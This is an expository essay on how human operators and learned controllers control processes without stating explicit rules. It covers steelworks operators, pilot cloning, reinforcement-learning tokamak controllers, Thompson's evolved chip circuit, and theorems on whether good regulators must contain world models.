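The students had 60 turns of practice, whereas people who run industrial plants may have years. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, recorded people thinking aloud as they shared out electricity among five furnaces in a simulated steelworks. The real steelworks paid severe penalties if it exceeded its electricity allowance in any half-hour, and made less steel if it used too little. Each furnace went through a cycle of about five hours, with stages that needed very different amounts of power. When consumption was running high, a controller could cut the supply to a furnace, but should wait if another furnace was about to reach a stage that used no power.

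Experienced operators and university students took part, and measures of control behaviour differed little between the two groups. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, so the record of actions showed little about how they chose them. The record of what they said showed much more. Bainbridge divided it into phrases and found that about a dozen routines accounted for most of it, such as reviewing the furnaces or choosing where to cut power. She drew the routines as flow diagrams, like parts of a computer program.

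The controllers hardly ever described their overall strategy, so Bainbridge had to infer from the order of their remarks what made them switch routines. They described qualitative decisions in some detail, but when they had to judge how large a change to make, they stated the result and rarely gave reasons. Cooke and Beishon had found the same with other slow processes. Judging the size of a change is the part of the job most like the reaction-vessel engineer's formula, which takes in an error and gives out a correction.

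Sometimes, however, controllers calculated aloud what a given cut would do to consumption and chose the cut with the effect they wanted. The most sophisticated experienced operators could work out the effect of a future change exactly, in kilowatt-hours. Beginners mainly reacted to errors after they appeared, and only slowly learned to take coming events into account. This fits badly with the Dreyfus account, in which explicit reasoning recedes as skill grows. But Bainbridge also observed that decisions people make often in similar circumstances become habitual and would not appear in a conscious report, so an operator could plan the next twenty minutes in words and still set the size of a correction by habit.

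The operator may once have had a reason and now be unable to give it because the work has become habit, whereas the students who ran the sugar factory never knew the equation. It is hard to tell these cases apart from a report made after years of practice.

Even a fluent explanation may be wrong. Bainbridge (1999), in *Verbal reports as evidence of the process operators knowledge*, first published in 1979, warned that a separate process may generate the report and distort what it describes. She concluded that verbal data can't test theories of mental behaviour, though they can still be useful in practice if the distortions are small. This also limits her earlier findings. The dozen routines are a good account of what the controllers said, but they describe how the controllers thought only if their words accurately reflected their thinking, as she had explicitly assumed in 1974.

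Duncan and Praetorius (1987), in *Knowledge capture*, used what process operators said to compile rules of thumb for diagnosing faults. They proposed a more practical test of how much knowledge they had captured, which was to use the rules in training. If trainees can find faults with the rules, the rules contain useful knowledge. Success would not show that the experts use the rules themselves, because a beginner may need a different method to reach the same answer.

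### Copying the pilot

Researchers can also try to write down a person's skill without asking the person to explain it. Donald Michie, who co-wrote the pole-balancing program BOXES, helped develop a method for this called behavioural cloning. *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples* describes two stages. First, a skilled operator controls the system while a computer records each situation and the operator's action. Then a learning program looks for rules that connect situations to actions.

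The best-known early experiment was by Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie in 1992. Three people each flew a simulated Cessna 150 along the same flight plan thirty times, and the researchers' program built decision trees from the records of these ninety flights. A decision tree is a series of tests of the situation, in which each result determines the next test and the last determines the action. In an invented example, if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its nose is less than 5 degrees above the horizon, the action is to pull the stick back slightly. To test the trees, the researchers converted them into an autopilot that flew the simulator.

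The autopilots could complete a flight, but they coped less well with noise and variation, and people found their rules hard to understand. Each question in a tree may be readable, like the entries in the BOXES table, but someone reading a long tree can't tell what the pilot was trying to do at any point. Rui Camacho later built an autopilot for a simulated F-16 from 72 separate behaviours, each with its own job, and a person could inspect any one of them and still have trouble predicting the flight.

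A clone can sometimes control the system more tightly than the person it copies. Michie's group first noticed this in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. People have lapses and respond inconsistently, and a program that learns general patterns from their behaviour discards some of that variation, so a clone that controls better may also be a less exact record of the person.

A pilot reacts to what the instruments showed a moment ago, and sometimes moves the controls in anticipation of what is coming. A program that pairs each action with the situation recorded at the same instant may therefore learn the wrong connection. In 2003 Isaac and Sammut corrected for both effects in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*. They also had the program learn first which goals a pilot sets, and then how the pilot uses the controls to reach them. The program can then reuse the skill of climbing to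 one height, for example, to climb to another. Isaac and Sammut reported that the learned manoeuvres worked on a flight path that included new manoeuvres, and they described the resulting trees as compact and comprehensible.

That readability came largely from researchers who decided that flying consists of goals and ways to reach them, and built this structure into the learning. The earlier programs had also learned from pilots' recorded actions, but without this structure they produced rules that people struggled to follow. Work of this kind continued in 2023, when Freitas, Camacho and Silva built control models of aerobatic manoeuvres from examples flown by human pilots, after selecting the best examples of each.

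A successful clone shows that somebody else can write down a workable version of a skill that its owner can't fully describe, but not that the pilot has the same decision tree in his head. Bainbridge cites a 1967 finding by Andrew that, for simple control tasks at least, working with an explicit model of the process and working without one can be mathematically equivalent. In the sugar factory, one player could use the equation to predict the result of every workforce and pick the best, while another could look up the answer in a memorised table of twelve entries. They would make the same choices as long as the target stayed at 9,000 tons, so a clone trained on those choices could not show which method a player used.

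The human evidence shows that people can know how to control something without explaining how they do it, so the racing network may know how to fly even though it can't explain its flying. The steelworks controllers knew how large a correction to make, though they mostly left this skill unexplained. But they could also name the furnace that would change stage next and predict how the change would affect the power supply. They therefore had explicit understanding of much of the process, which the racing network lacks.

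## Learned controllers on real machines

Unlike players of the sugar-factory game, who controlled a process without knowing its equation, physicists who run tokamaks have good equations for how magnetic coils move a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity. But designing a controller that turns those equations into commands for every coil, thousands of times a second, is slow and specialised work. Several groups now use trial-and-error learning for much of it.

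A learned controller could go beyond its makers in two ways. It could control a process well using a policy that nobody wrote, or its success could depend on effects that no human model of the process contains. The fusion controllers do the first, but with one partial exception there is no sign that they do the second.

### Why a tall plasma is unstable

Physicists prefer a plasma whose cross-section is taller than it is wide, because it holds heat better. The plasma carries a large electric current around the ring. Coils above and below it can carry current in the same direction, and because parallel currents attract, the coils pull on both ends of the plasma and stretch it.

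When the plasma is halfway between the coils, their pulls cancel. If it drifts up by a millimetre, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one more weakly, so the plasma moves further up. The metal vessel slows this down, because the moving plasma induces currents in the walls that oppose the motion. But those currents die away, and the displacement keeps growing.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) stabilised a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide. An uncorrected displacement of this plasma would grow at a rate of about 1,400 per second, doubling every half a millisecond. Their controller acted every tenth of a millisecond, in which time the displacement would grow by about 15%. The reaction vessel in the first section was unstable in much the same way.

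A plasma that escapes can put severe forces on the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak built by the Chinese company ENN. Of these, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement accounted for 77% of the identified causes. The paper also sets out the theory, which combines the balance of forces in the plasma with circuit equations for the coils, the metal plates and the vessel. One version of the resulting model has 386 state variables, which the researchers reduced to two so that they could design a conventional controller. People can therefore model this process well, even if they struggle to write the best policy for controlling it.

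### One network for nineteen coils

Degrave and colleagues worked on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. To build a conventional controller for it, engineers calculate a schedule of coil currents in advance, then add separate PID loops for the plasma's height, radial position and total current. They usually add another loop that estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and corrects it. Engineers have to redo much of this work whenever physicists want a different shape.

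The researchers replaced all of it with a single network that turned magnetic measurements and targets into voltages for 19 coils. They supplied a simulator based on the force-balance and circuit equations, and added the delays and noise they measured on the real machine. They also wrote a reward for matching the requested shape, position and current, and ended a simulated run if it entered a region where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. Trial and error set the network's 266,280 parameters, usually in one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

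The network then controlled the real plasma without further adjustment. In a basic test, its typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, in a vessel 51 cm wide. It also kept two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full planned period. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably stabilise droplets too, but only after a great deal of engineering. The droplets are therefore better evidence that learning reduces the work of designing new control laws than that it finds control laws engineers could not.

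Training produced some behaviour that nobody had specified. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the network learned to produce a plasma with low elongation, which removed the vertical instability. A physicist can explain this solution in a sentence: without the stretching, the plasma no longer runs away. Some policies also used two groups of coils together to drive the plasma current, although conventional designs usually keep the two groups strictly separate.

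### Avoiding an instability that is too slow to calculate

The partial exception comes from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The magnetic field inside a tokamak forms nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. In a tearing instability, some of these surfaces break and reconnect, energy escapes, and the plasma may disrupt. High pressure helps fusion but tends to trigger the instability, and under some conditions lowering the pressure can trigger it too. Physicists can calculate whether a plasma is about to tear, but the simulations are far too slow to use during a discharge.

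Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by training their controller in a neural network model fitted to records of past discharges. The model predicted the pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, together with a "tearability" score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of tearing. The researchers called the model a black box that could not explicitly give the cause of an instability.

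The controller chose the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape, and conventional software converted these choices into commands for individual beams and coils. The reward was simple:

- if tearability is below the threshold, reward = pressure
- otherwise, reward = threshold − tearability

With a threshold of 0.5 and a normalised pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 when tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 when tearability is 0.6. Azarakhsh Jalalvand, one of the researchers, explained in IFLScience's *AI just cleared a big hurdle on the road to nuclear fusion* that the team gave the program a goal and something to avoid, without teaching it all the physics.

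On the real machine, a large tearing instability developed after 2.6 seconds under a conventional controller with a target pressure of 2.3, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. Learned controllers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 sustained the plasma to the planned end. With a threshold of 0.2, the controller was so conservative that it often cut the beam power to a preset minimum, which its training had not included. When an instability developed at 5.5 seconds, the controller could not reduce the power further, and the plasma was lost.

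The test consisted of a handful of discharges in one experimental session. The plasma's survival is better evidence than the tearability figures, which come from the same fitted model used to train the controller and so are not an independent check.

The controller had learned from regularities in past discharges that nobody had derived from the equations. In that sense it went beyond any theory that operators could have used in time. Its success need not have depended on effects missing from plasma physics, which describes tearing, although researchers are still investigating what triggers it. Egemen Kolemen, whose group did the work, suggested in NEI Magazine's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* that such models "may have certain things that they can teach us too". He was expressing a hope for later research, and the experiment itself produced no new physics.

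### Control from raw magnetic signals

Because magnetic sensors do not measure a plasma's shape directly, the conventional system on DIII-D first reconstructs it by looking for a shape that satisfies the force-balance equation and fits the readings. It then calculates how to correct that shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a network that skips the reconstruction. The network takes in the magnetic readings and coil currents and sends commands for 18 coils 4,000 times a second.

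Training still relied on physics, since the simulator solved the force-balance equation and modelled the flow of heat. The critic also received the exact plasma boundary, which the actor never received. After training, the researchers discarded the critic, and the actor worked from the sensors alone.

The researchers measured errors over the last tenth of a second of control in 11 discharges. With the better-documented of their later controllers, the boundary's average distance from its target was less than 1.2 cm in most cases. The vertical position of the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself, was off by about 4 cm. In an earlier discharge, they switched off the separate fast system for vertical stabilisation while the network was running, and control was no worse. But the network used 15% less total coil current than the reference discharge, which, together with a higher plasma pressure,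 let the outer boundary move significantly closer to the wall.

Each of these networks was trained to hold one shape. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move between many shapes. They picked 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 recorded on DIII-D and switched the target at random every quarter of a second. Training covered roughly 4,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs of starting and target shapes. In each simulated run, they also blanked out about 30% of the magnetic sensors and gave the network no information about which ones were missing.

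In simulation, the average error was 2 cm for a shape that had not appeared in training and about 5 cm for some extreme shapes. The network also controlled the real coils through two changes of shape, although the evidence from the machine is mostly qualitative. Here too the designers contributed more than a score. They chose how to describe the problem, by requiring the network to estimate during training how far eight points on the boundary were from their targets.

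### A policy that fits on graph paper

Xing and colleagues' controller for EXL-50U has the much narrower job of keeping the plasma at the right height. The basic version receives one number, the plasma's vertical displacement, and returns one voltage between −180 and 180 volts. Its reward at each step is how much closer the plasma has moved to the midplane, so going from 4 mm away to 3 mm away earns a reward of 1 mm. Training took 100,000 steps in a model reconstructed from a single earlier discharge.

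The learned controller took over in more than ten real discharges and kept the plasma stable during its allotted time. In seven of them, the researchers compared it with the machine's usual PID controller. Average errors were typically 1–5 mm for both, and the learned controller used less voltage every time. However, the PID controller always ran for the 100 milliseconds before the takeover and the learned controller for the 100 milliseconds after it, so a change in the plasma could account for part of the difference. In one discharge, tracking became visibly worse when the plasma current began to fall.

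A simulated test gave a more mixed result. The PID controller had less than half the network's time-weighted error, but the network used about a third less voltage. The researchers then added to the network a term for the accumulated error, as in a PID controller, which is one of the oldest techniques in control engineering. With this term, the network had less than half the PID controller's error and still used less voltage.

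The EXL-50U network has four layers of 256 neurons and nearly 200,000 adjustable numbers, but its basic version takes one number as input and outputs one number. Anybody with a copy could feed in displacements from −50 to 50 mm and draw its whole policy as a curve. With the accumulated error as a second input, the policy would be a surface. People could therefore easily state the policy after training, even though nobody wrote it beforehand. A network with more than a hundred inputs can't be drawn this way, and the lack of a readable rule is an obstacle mainly for networks like that.

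### An unexplained stretch on the way up

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer task, though only in simulation. A network raises the current in a model of the Chinese tokamak EAST. Each simulated run starts with a small round plasma resting against the inner wall. The controller has to enlarge the plasma, add fuel, and then detach it from the wall by forming two X-points, which guide escaping particles towards a part of the vessel called the divertor. It must then keep the plasma in that state until 1.2 seconds have passed.

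The researchers tested one trained network on 1,024 combinations of targets. It formed the divertor in 86% of them, kept it for at least half a second in 67%, and held it to the end in 58%. Success depended heavily on the current requested:

| Target current | Scenarios | Divertor formed | Held to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 74% |
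| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 28% |

Adishchev and colleagues believe many of the failures at high current happened because the machine could not reach the targets without extra heating. They also found that the controller is likely to form the divertor when the plasma's minor radius (half its width) in centimetres is greater than 0.204 times the current in kiloamperes, minus 37.8. At 300 kA, the radius should be above about 23.5 cm. People can use this short rule to predict fairly well where the controller will succeed without being able to explain how it does so.

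The network surprised the researchers by stretching the plasma much faster than specified just before detaching it from the wall. In one run, the target elongation rose steadily from about 1 to 1.95 over 0.6 seconds. After 0.2 seconds the elongation should have been about 1.3, but it was already 1.8. The same behaviour appeared in almost all the versions the researchers trained, with different settings and random starting points, so it was probably not an accident of one training run.

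The reward partly explains this. Forming the divertor earned a bonus of 1 per step, as much as a perfect score on everything else combined, so the network could score higher overall by briefly missing its other targets. That explains why it could depart from the requested shape, but not why it made the plasma taller. The researchers suggested that the extra height makes the transition smoother and the plasma more stable, but they did not test this. One test would be to retrain the network with the elongation forced to follow its schedule and see whether the transition fails more often.

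The simulation also relied on a conventional controller throughout for vertical stability, the hardest short-term problem. Adishchev and colleagues consider their network good enough for planning discharges but not for running them in real time.

### The control law and the theory

The plasma's early stretch shows that a controller can do something unexplained without going beyond human theory. People wrote the simulator's equations, and whatever made the taller plasma advantageous followed from those equations and the reward. The sugar factory was a much simpler case of the same thing. Its equation determined the best workforce, but the averaging rule wasn't explicit until somebody solved for it. That takes one line of algebra, while nobody has found an equivalent for a dozen coils and a plasma that changes shape.

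Training in a simulator also limits what a controller can discover, because trial and error rewards a policy only for effects that the simulator contains. A policy can benefit from other useful properties of the real plasma only by luck. Degrave and colleagues took their success on the real machine as evidence that the simulator was accurate enough, which supports the theory. They trained only in simulation, but noted that a policy could be trained further on the tokamak itself. It might then learn effects that the simulator lacks.

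All these policies were unwritten before training. Whether anyone can state the larger ones as a usable rule is still open.

### Racing against people

Nobody steers a plasma by hand, so the fusion controllers can be compared only with other machines, but drone racing allows a comparison with human pilots. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their learned controller, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Networks did better at the 2025 championship. Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, has beaten elite amateurs and, by Sony's account, professionals.

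These victories show that a learned policy can beat both written control laws and tacit human skill. But the machines also sense and react faster than people do, so the victories don't show that the policy is better in every respect. Swift's makers supplied a simulator based on the physics of flight and corrected it with errors they measured in real flights. Those measurements could include effects that nobody had worked out from theory, such as complicated airflow around the drone. But people still had to collect the measurements and build them into the simulator before the policy could learn from them.

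### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used no simulator. In an experiment published in 1996, he let a program configure a 10-by-10 corner of a chip whose cells and connections can be set by a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time. This was hard because each cell responds in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat.

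The program used artificial evolution, another form of trial and error. It began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how well the output separated the two tones. It then made the next 50 from the better strings, with some mixing and random changes. After several thousand rounds, the chip gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

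Thompson held the cells at fixed values one after another to find out which ones mattered. Fewer than forty of the hundred did. Some of these had no wired path through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. He suggested that they were influencing their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers work hard to keep such effects from mattering. The usual model of a chip as a set of logic gates leaves these effects out, so a search in a simulator built on that model could not have found this circuit.

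The circuit therefore relied on effects outside the theory that engineers use to design such chips. None of the tokamak controllers clearly went beyond existing theory in this way. Known physics explains electromagnetic coupling, but people had no model of these particular effects in this chip.

Thompson also had a complete record of the design in only 1,800 bits, but those bits did not fully describe the circuit's skill. When he loaded them into another part of the same chip, the circuit performed worse, because its skill depended partly on the piece of silicon where the trial and error had taken place. The weights of a racing network, by contrast, can be copied to any suitable computer and will give practically the same commands.

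## Theorems on whether a good controller must contain a model

Most of the fusion networks learned in physics simulators but ran without them afterwards. They may have kept some version of the physics, or only a set of useful responses. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to settle such questions by proving that anything that controls a process well enough must contain a model of it.

How much such a proof establishes depends on what counts as a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even the term "world model" is still loosely defined. If the question is what a controller knows about a process, a model should at least contain enough information to predict the effects of actions, but some of the theorems require much less.

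### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a good controller must contain a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the engineer Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat. They considered a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state with an action, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the action. They called a regulator successful if it kept the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability, so it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

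Suppose the weather changes a room's temperature by −1, 0 or +1 degree, and a regulator that senses the weather can change the temperature by the same amounts. If the regulator always cancels the weather's effect, the temperature stays constant, so its entropy is zero. Each kind of weather is then paired with one action, and Conant and Ashby called this kind of mapping from states to actions a model.

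Some successful regulators have no such mapping. In a room with two identical heaters, a regulator could toss a coin to choose between them and keep the temperature just as steady. Conant and Ashby therefore limited their claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". If a regulator varied between actions with different outcomes when the system was in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome was more common overall, so the best regulators never do this. If several actions have the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

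This falls short of the paper's title because it covers only the simplest good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the proof shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which may take the same action in every state. For example, if the room has a shutter that keeps the weather out completely, a perfect regulator can keep it closed. Low entropy also isn't the same as good control, because a regulator that always heats the room to 40 degrees achieves zero entropy.

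The original theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says that the theorem has little immediate use with neural networks and that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

The engineer's formula for the reaction vessel, *a* = −0.7 × *s*, is a model by Conant and Ashby's definition because it gives one correction for each deviation. But nobody could infer from it that deviations in this vessel grow by a fifth every minute, because the same formula would stabilise a vessel in which they grew by half, or one in which they shrank by a tenth without correction. Conant and Ashby drew the corollary that the brain, as far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn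 by forming models of its environment. That may well be true, but their theorem supports it only in the weak sense of "model" that the formula satisfies.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used an eighteenth-century machine to argue against the idea that skilled control needs internal representations. The machine, James Watt's governor, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

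A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. The governor has no such separate steps. According to Tonneau, van Gelder suggested in 1995 that cognition was more like the governor, which he thought had no representations, than like a digital computer. One of his reasons was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously influence each other, a relationship he considered too intricate for one simply to represent the other.

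The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does stand in for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. An admirer of van Gelder's argument conceded in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be partly right.

Even if Bechtel is right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, it represents only the current speed. Someone who knew the angle exactly still couldn't predict how much the engine would speed up if the valve opened another centimetre. The governor is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that control requires a predictive model, but not to what Conant and Ashby proved, because a valve setting that depends on the speed satisfies their definition of a model.

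Under a heavier load, however, the engine needs more steam. The valve stays further open only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly, so the engine settles slightly below its intended speed. Removing this error completely requires something the governor lacks.

### A stored record of the disturbance

Let *x* be the engine's departure from its target speed, *u* the push from the controller, and *d* the drag from the load. In suitable units, with *x*′ for the rate at which *x* changes, a simplified engine obeys:

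*x*′ = *u* − *d*

Suppose the drag is 1 and the controller works like the governor, with *u* = −2*x*. The speed stops changing when −2*x* − 1 = 0, so it settles at *x* = −0.5. A stronger response reduces the error but never removes it. With *u* = −20*x*, the speed settles at −0.05.

Now give the controller a stored number *z* that accumulates the error:

*z*′ = *x*

*u* = −2*x* − *z*

While the engine runs too slowly, *z* keeps falling, which adds to the push. The system settles only when *x* is zero. The push must then equal the drag of 1, so *z* settles at −1. If the drag rises to 3, *z* settles at −3. The controller has no sensor for the load, but anyone who reads *z* can tell how heavy it is.

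A fixed extra push would also work for one particular load. The policy *u* = −2*x* + 1 removes the error when the drag is 1, but with a drag of 3 the speed settles at −1. To remove the error for a steady load of any size, the controller has to determine the size of the load and store it.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this in 1976 as the internal model principle. A controller that exactly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. A constant drag has a rate of change of zero, as does *z* once the error has gone, so the accumulator is a copy of the process that generates constants.

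A drag that rises and falls like a wave requires something else. If *d* = sin *t*, the controller with the accumulator leaves the speed swinging by 0.5 in each direction. A controller with two stored numbers can remove the swing:

*p*′ = *q*

*q*′ = *x* − *p*

*u* = −2*x* − *q*

When *x* is zero, *p* and *q* oscillate at the same frequency as the drag, and *q* settles into the oscillation that cancels it. If the drag starts to oscillate twice as fast, the frequencies no longer match and the speed swings by about 0.42 in each direction.

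This theorem uses a much stricter definition of a model than Conant and Ashby's, but it requires a model only of the disturbance. The controller does not contain the equation for the engine. Ruffini also notes that the classical principle applies to linear systems and that no equally general version exists for nonlinear ones. A controller that is allowed to make small errors does not need a model of the disturbance.

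The principle helps explain why Xing and colleagues' network for the EXL-50U tokamak became more accurate in simulation after they added the accumulated error. The basic version could not store a record of a steady disturbance.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. They showed that if an agent is sufficiently competent at pursuing many different goals in the same environment, its policy contains a predictive model of that environment.

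The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in order, and chooses its actions without randomness. The number of steps in a goal is its depth. The agent can be imperfect, but a failure rate of 0.1 means that its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth is at least 90% of the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72%.

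To recover a probability, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 30% of attempts, and an experimenter wants to find this figure from the robot's choices. The experimenter gives it an either-or goal:

- press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

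The robot has to commit with its first action. When *k* is 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice, so a perfect agent presses the right button. When *k* is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it presses the left. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 3, and estimates the door's probability of opening on each try as 3/10.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only if the two options are close. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. More attempts narrow the range. If *p* is the true probability, *n* the goal depth and δ the failure rate, the error in the estimate is at most:

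√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one to get back to the door and push it and one for the result, so ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives:

| True probability | Goal depth | Largest error | Error as a share of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.0105 | 2% |
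| 0.01 | 51 | 0.021 | 210% |
| 0.01 | 5,001 | 0.0021 | 21% |

At depth 51, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice that probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard of competence while treating the event as impossible. Similarly, a tokamak controller might handle all common events well but have no information about a rare event that ends the discharge.

Even quite incompetent agents must encode an accurate model if their goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 only has to do a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but at depth 451 the error bound for a probability of 0.5 is again 0.105.

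Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records enabled it to handle deeper goals. It failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging for the method, though an environment with 20 states is tiny compared with those of the machines described earlier.

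*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines agents that are competent at only some of the goals they could be given. Such an agent's policy would also look competent in some different environment, so no one can work out every transition probability from the policy alone. The paper suggests that general agents are typically close to optimal only at critical points, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through, and that people can recover an accurate model at those points. This resembles the reaction vessel case, where one formula suited vessels that behaved very differently.

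### Agents that look one step ahead, or act at random

Richens and colleagues also proved that some agents need no world model. They considered a myopic agent, which has to reach its goal immediately after its first action. It needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If pushing opens a door with probability 0.6 and pulling with probability 0.5, it pushes, and it would also push if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. Because the same policy is perfect in both cases, knowing the policy places no useful limit on any single probability.

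In the original theorem, the agent sees everything in its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions, but had to require that the agent's chance of success be more than half the best possible. Without this requirement, the theorem would have to cover an agent that tosses a coin between two options, one of which must succeed. Its 50% chance of success is at least half the best possible, but its choices reveal nothing about its environment.

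The bound for random agents is looser. At a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 instead of 0.105, and about 0.013 at depth 5,001 instead of 0.0105.

The extension to partial observation has an odd result, which Cifuentes acknowledges. The theorem still applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. If the robot can't see whether the door has opened, or even where it is, it can still complete its ten attempts by moving at random, because with no time limit it will eventually push the door often enough. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge. To choose well, the robot must act as if it had the right probability for an event it can't observe, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell.

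This happens because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be perfect without knowing the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. Most real controllers have to act quickly on what their sensors report, so both points limit how far the extension applies to them.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions that serve the same purpose. The agent chooses between having the door open on the next attempt and having it stay shut several times in a row. If the true probability that the door opens is 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34% chance, so a perfect agent prefers them to one success. Four failures in a row have only a 24% chance, so it prefers the success. These two choices alone show that the probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With these questions, the error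 also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

### Changed environments and causes

Transition probabilities don't determine what causes what. Suppose a vessel has two gauges that always move together because one drives the other. An agent can plan using the combined readings without knowing which gauge is the driver. But it needs to know this to predict what happens if someone jams one of them, since jamming the driver stops both gauges, while jamming the other leaves the driver moving.

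According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent that performs well across a family of interventions like this must have learned an approximate causal model of the process. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later extended this result to some tasks that involve a series of decisions.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, a tokamak network that can hold the plasma in many different shapes may have no information about what would happen if a coil failed.

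In all these proofs, the agent is told which task or environment it is in, and the model is recovered by comparing its policies across tasks. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that isn't told this and has only its own past observations. Any information about its present environment must then be in its memory, just as the engine controller's stored number *z* held the size of the load.

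### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues' result covers every good regulator but uses a different definition of having a model. An observer chooses a set of acceptable conditions, and a regulator is good if, from at least one starting point, it keeps the whole system within those conditions forever. They proved that the observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates correctly as new measurements arrive.

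For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. At the start of each minute, the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 if the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 if it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 19 and 21, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22. When the room reaches 22 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater off, and the new belief is also correct. The beliefs may be vaguer than the measurements justify, because the theorem allows the regulator to forget.

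Virgo and colleagues point out that the definition also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its only belief, which never changes, is that the door is in an acceptable position. They call this model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change as she eliminates suspects. Many regulators lie between the two, and the theorem doesn't measure where they fall.

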